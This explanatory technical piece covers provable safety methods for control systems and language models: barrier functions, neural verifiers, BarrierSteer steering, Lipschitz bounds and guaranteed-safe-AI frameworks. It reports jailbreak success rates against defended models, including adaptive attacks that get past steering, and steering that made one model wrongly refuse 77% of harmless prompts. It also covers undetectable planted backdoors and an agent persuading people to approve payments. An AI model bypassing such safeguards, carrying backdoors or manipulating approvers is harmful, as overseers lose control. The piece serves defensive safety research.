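To prove this, suppose a path starts at B ≤ 0 and later reaches an unsafe state, where B > 0. Because B changes continuously, there is a last moment before the path reaches that state when B is zero, and B is positive between the two. But the third condition makes B negative just after that moment, which is a contradiction.

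For example, let x′ = −x + u, where u is an outside push that never exceeds 0.5 in either direction. The system starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 0.8, and reaching |x| = 1 would be a disaster. Take B = x² − 0.64. It is at least 0.36 at every unsafe state and at most zero at every starting state. It equals zero where |x| = 0.8, and there

dB/dt = 2x(−x + u) ≤ −1.28 + 0.80 = −0.48.

So x never leaves the range from −0.8 to 0.8. The proof covers every permitted push, including one that an adversary adjusts from moment to moment.

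B can rise while it is below zero, so it need not be monotone. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 survey, notes that many versions require B never to rise along any path. It also notes that failing to find a barrier does not prove that a system is unsafe. For example, if the push can be as large as 0.9, the barrier above fails because dB/dt can reach +0.16 at |x| = 0.8, but the system is still safe because x² − 0.9025 is a valid barrier.

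A control barrier function applies when a controller can choose actions that affect how a system moves. The function h is usually defined to be positive at safe states, and some available action must always keep dh/dt ≥ −αh for a fixed α > 0. If the controller always takes such an action, h can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Suppose a robot moves at speed u towards a wall at x = 1, with h = 1 − x and α = 1. The condition is then u ≤ 1 − x, so at x = 0.9 the robot may approach at a speed of at most 0.1. The planner that chooses the speed can be a huge neural network that nobody understands. If it outputs 0.5 at x = 0.9, a filter can reduce the speed to 0.1, and it can pass through unchanged any speed that already meets the condition.

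### Training and checking neural barriers

Barriers for complicated machines are hard to find by hand, so researchers train a small neural network to serve as B. The controller may also be a neural network. Ordinary training tests the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must then check all the states in between.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one leading verifier checks a barrier condition. It takes a box of states and bounds each operation in the network above and below by linear functions. For example, when the input z is between −1 and 1, ReLU lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Combining these bounds gives a guaranteed bound on the barrier condition over the whole box. If that bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each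 part. Splitting at z = 0 removes the error for this ReLU, because it is linear on each half. The verifier ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to verify a barrier network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. An exact solver timed out on the same network. A smaller network for another problem took 36 minutes and three million regions. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead build the check into training. Their loss uses guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid. Training succeeded in every run on 13 test problems, the largest with nine state variables.

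The number of state variables is the main obstacle. Splitting each variable's range in half gives 512 boxes for nine variables and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a neural controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and proved that nearby flight paths converge. In a comparison by *SCORE* (2026), neural certificates checked by exact solvers handled at most two variables within ten minutes. The paper's own method handled 500 on a linear system, but it gives statistical evidence rather than a proof.

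Safety can be proved for much larger systems if they preserve order. On a motorway, more cars now never means fewer cars later, so if the most crowded starting state is safe, all the less crowded ones are too. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this property to check only the corners of each box of states. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators. The oscillator network took 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes. The method also requires that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as with a limit on congestion.

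A language model's hidden state often has thousands of numbers, but size alone no longer rules out finding a barrier function. The remaining obstacles are that language models do not preserve order in this way and that nobody can specify which hidden states are unsafe. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger order-preserving one, although the resulting bounds may be too loose to help.

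### Barriers inside a language model

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn the unsafe set from examples. They run a language model on harmful and harmless conversations, record the model's hidden state at each token of the answer, and train small networks to tell the two groups apart. Every token of a harmful answer is labelled unsafe, even a harmless opening word. The classifier's score b is the control barrier function, with b ≥ 0 meaning safe.

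When a new hidden state has a negative score, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the model's latest step that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b equals that number. If the state was 0.2 and the model moves it to −0.1, then with the default α = 0.01 the method replaces −0.1 with 0.201. If the state is already well inside the unsafe region, the condition requires the violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it takes about 70 tokens.

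According to the theorem, each correction satisfies the condition for the learned barrier, so the safe region is locally invariant. The theorem assumes that the hidden state moves as the correction directs over one short step, but the network actually computes the next hidden state afresh from the text. The theorem also does not establish whether the barrier has learned to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, as Tran, Verma and colleagues acknowledge.

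The rest of the evidence is experimental. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first for nine standard methods and then for an adaptive attack that optimises against the defended model.

| Model | Standard, undefended | Standard, defended | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
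| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The training data included the nine standard methods, though the tests used new harmful requests. BarrierSteer is a useful defence, and it adds only 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects. The theorem still holds when an attacker gets past BarrierSteer 53% of the time, because the hidden state can satisfy the learned barrier while the text is harmful.

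Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model much less useful. With α = 1, the adaptive attack on Qwen2-1.5B succeeded only 3% of the time. However, the model wrongly refused 77% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from 28% without steering, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

One could also define a barrier over a whole dialogue, with the conversation so far as the state and the user's next message as the outside disturbance. A proof would then have to show that the model has a safe reply to every possible message. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token messages, and the corner check for motorways has no obvious equivalent here.

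### Limiting a network's sensitivity

A limit on sensitivity doesn't require anyone to label hidden states as safe or unsafe. A network f has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all inputs x₁ and x₂. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. For a single weight matrix, this is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, known as its spectral norm. ReLU never magnifies a difference. If three matrices have spectral norms of 2, 1.5 and 3, a ReLU network built from them therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9.

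The product can be far higher than the network's exact constant. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the exact constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of a large network is usually infeasible, so in practice the guarantee uses the product as an upper bound.

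After each training step, developers can enforce the bound by shrinking any matrix that exceeds its limit. Suppose a matrix stretches three directions by factors of 4, 1 and 0.5, and the limit is 2. Spectral normalisation halves the whole matrix, which gives 2, 0.5 and 0.25. Spectral capping reduces only the factor above the limit, which gives 2, 1 and 0.5.

Ordinary weight decay can also enforce a limit if the optimiser takes steps of bounded size. A step of the optimiser Muon adds at most the learning rate η to a weight matrix's spectral norm w, while weight decay with coefficient λ removes ληw. The two balance at w = 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 a matrix whose norm starts below 10 stays below 10. Unlike the conservation laws of gradient flow, this limit holds for finite steps and noisy batches.

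Transformers need other changes too, because standard attention has no Lipschitz bound. A residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input, can double the sensitivity at every layer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced this sum with a weighted average, rescaled attention and removed the normalisation layers. A tiny model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the next characters or tokens on Shakespeare. Results were much less encouraging for models with 145 million weights trained on web text.

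| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 10 | 21.2% |
| Limited | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Limited, with four times the training data | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | None | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. The network's real sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. But that measurement covers only one batch, so it can't guarantee low sensitivity for every input.

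A small constant would guarantee that small changes to the input have small effects on the output. Suppose that no output score can change by more than 10 times the size of the change to the input, and that the score for "refuse" is 4 points higher than the score for "comply". A change of size δ can lower the first score by at most 10δ and raise the second by at most 10δ, which narrows the gap by at most 20δ, so no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the decision. If the constant is 10²⁶⁴ instead of 10, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁴.

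Even the bound of 10 in the table is weaker than this example suggests, because Newhouse and colleagues measure the change in the output by its root mean square over all the scores. With about 50,000 scores, a single score can change by up to √50,000, or about 224, times the root mean square.

Such guarantees suit images and sensor readings, where an attacker may add noise too faint to notice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, both with 45% accuracy. The one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619.

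Built-in sensitivity limits suit language much less well. Replacing one word can greatly change the numbers the network receives, so a reworded request can fall outside the guarantee. A useful assistant also has to respond very differently to "delete the file" and "don't delete the file", and a low Lipschitz constant limits this sensitivity as much as the harmful kind. Nor does a low constant guarantee safety, since a network that complies with every request has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

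### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general form for guarantees of this type. It has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

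In the earlier example, the world model is x′ = −x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, the specification is |x| < 1, and the verifier is the short calculation with B. This approach requires a trusted model of the world instead of the trusted reference model required for a density-ratio bound.

The proof applies only to the world model, so its guarantee may not hold for the real system. If the real system obeys x′ = −0.4x + u, a steady push of 0.5 carries x towards 1.25 and past the limit, even though the proof is correct. Similarly, a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) represents a quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate one, so a proof about the network doesn't automatically cover the real machine. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate prediction isn't enough for safety, because errors in observation,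 memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and that it should overestimate the range of effects where possible. The barrier in the example works for x′ = −kx + u with any k above 0.625, so an engineer who knows only that k is between 0.7 and 1.3 still has a proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems can learn world models with measurable error. If the predicted x′ is wrong by at most 0.2, we can treat the error as part of the push, and the proof still works.

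These replies are convincing for a chemical plant but much less so for an assistant with millions of users. A world model conservative enough to include everything those users might do with an answer would probably include harm as a possible result whatever the answer was, so the verifier would have to reject almost every answer.

Writing the specification is a separate problem, because "harmful text" is harder to define than a temperature limit. BarrierSteer shows what can happen when a trained classifier replaces a definition. The proposal allows for a set of specifications, so developers who are unsure can require a system to satisfy all the plausible ones, though this doesn't help with a harm that all of them omit.

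Developers can make more progress by specifying actions instead of meanings. Suppose an agent must never send a payment without a signed approval. A small program can check each payment for a valid signature, and engineers can verify that program without analysing the billions of weights in the agent. If every payment passes through the check, the limit survives retraining and does not weaken as the agent gets smarter, although it doesn't stop the agent from persuading someone to sign an approval.

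Cryptographic results largely rule out the alternative of certifying any finished network by computing some quantity from its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, in some cases even with full access to the weights and training data. No efficiently computable quantity can therefore separate every network with such a backdoor from every clean one. A verifier that never approves a backdoored network must also reject nearly all the clean networks it cannot distinguish from backdoored ones, so developers who want a proof of safety have to build their networks in a way that allows one.
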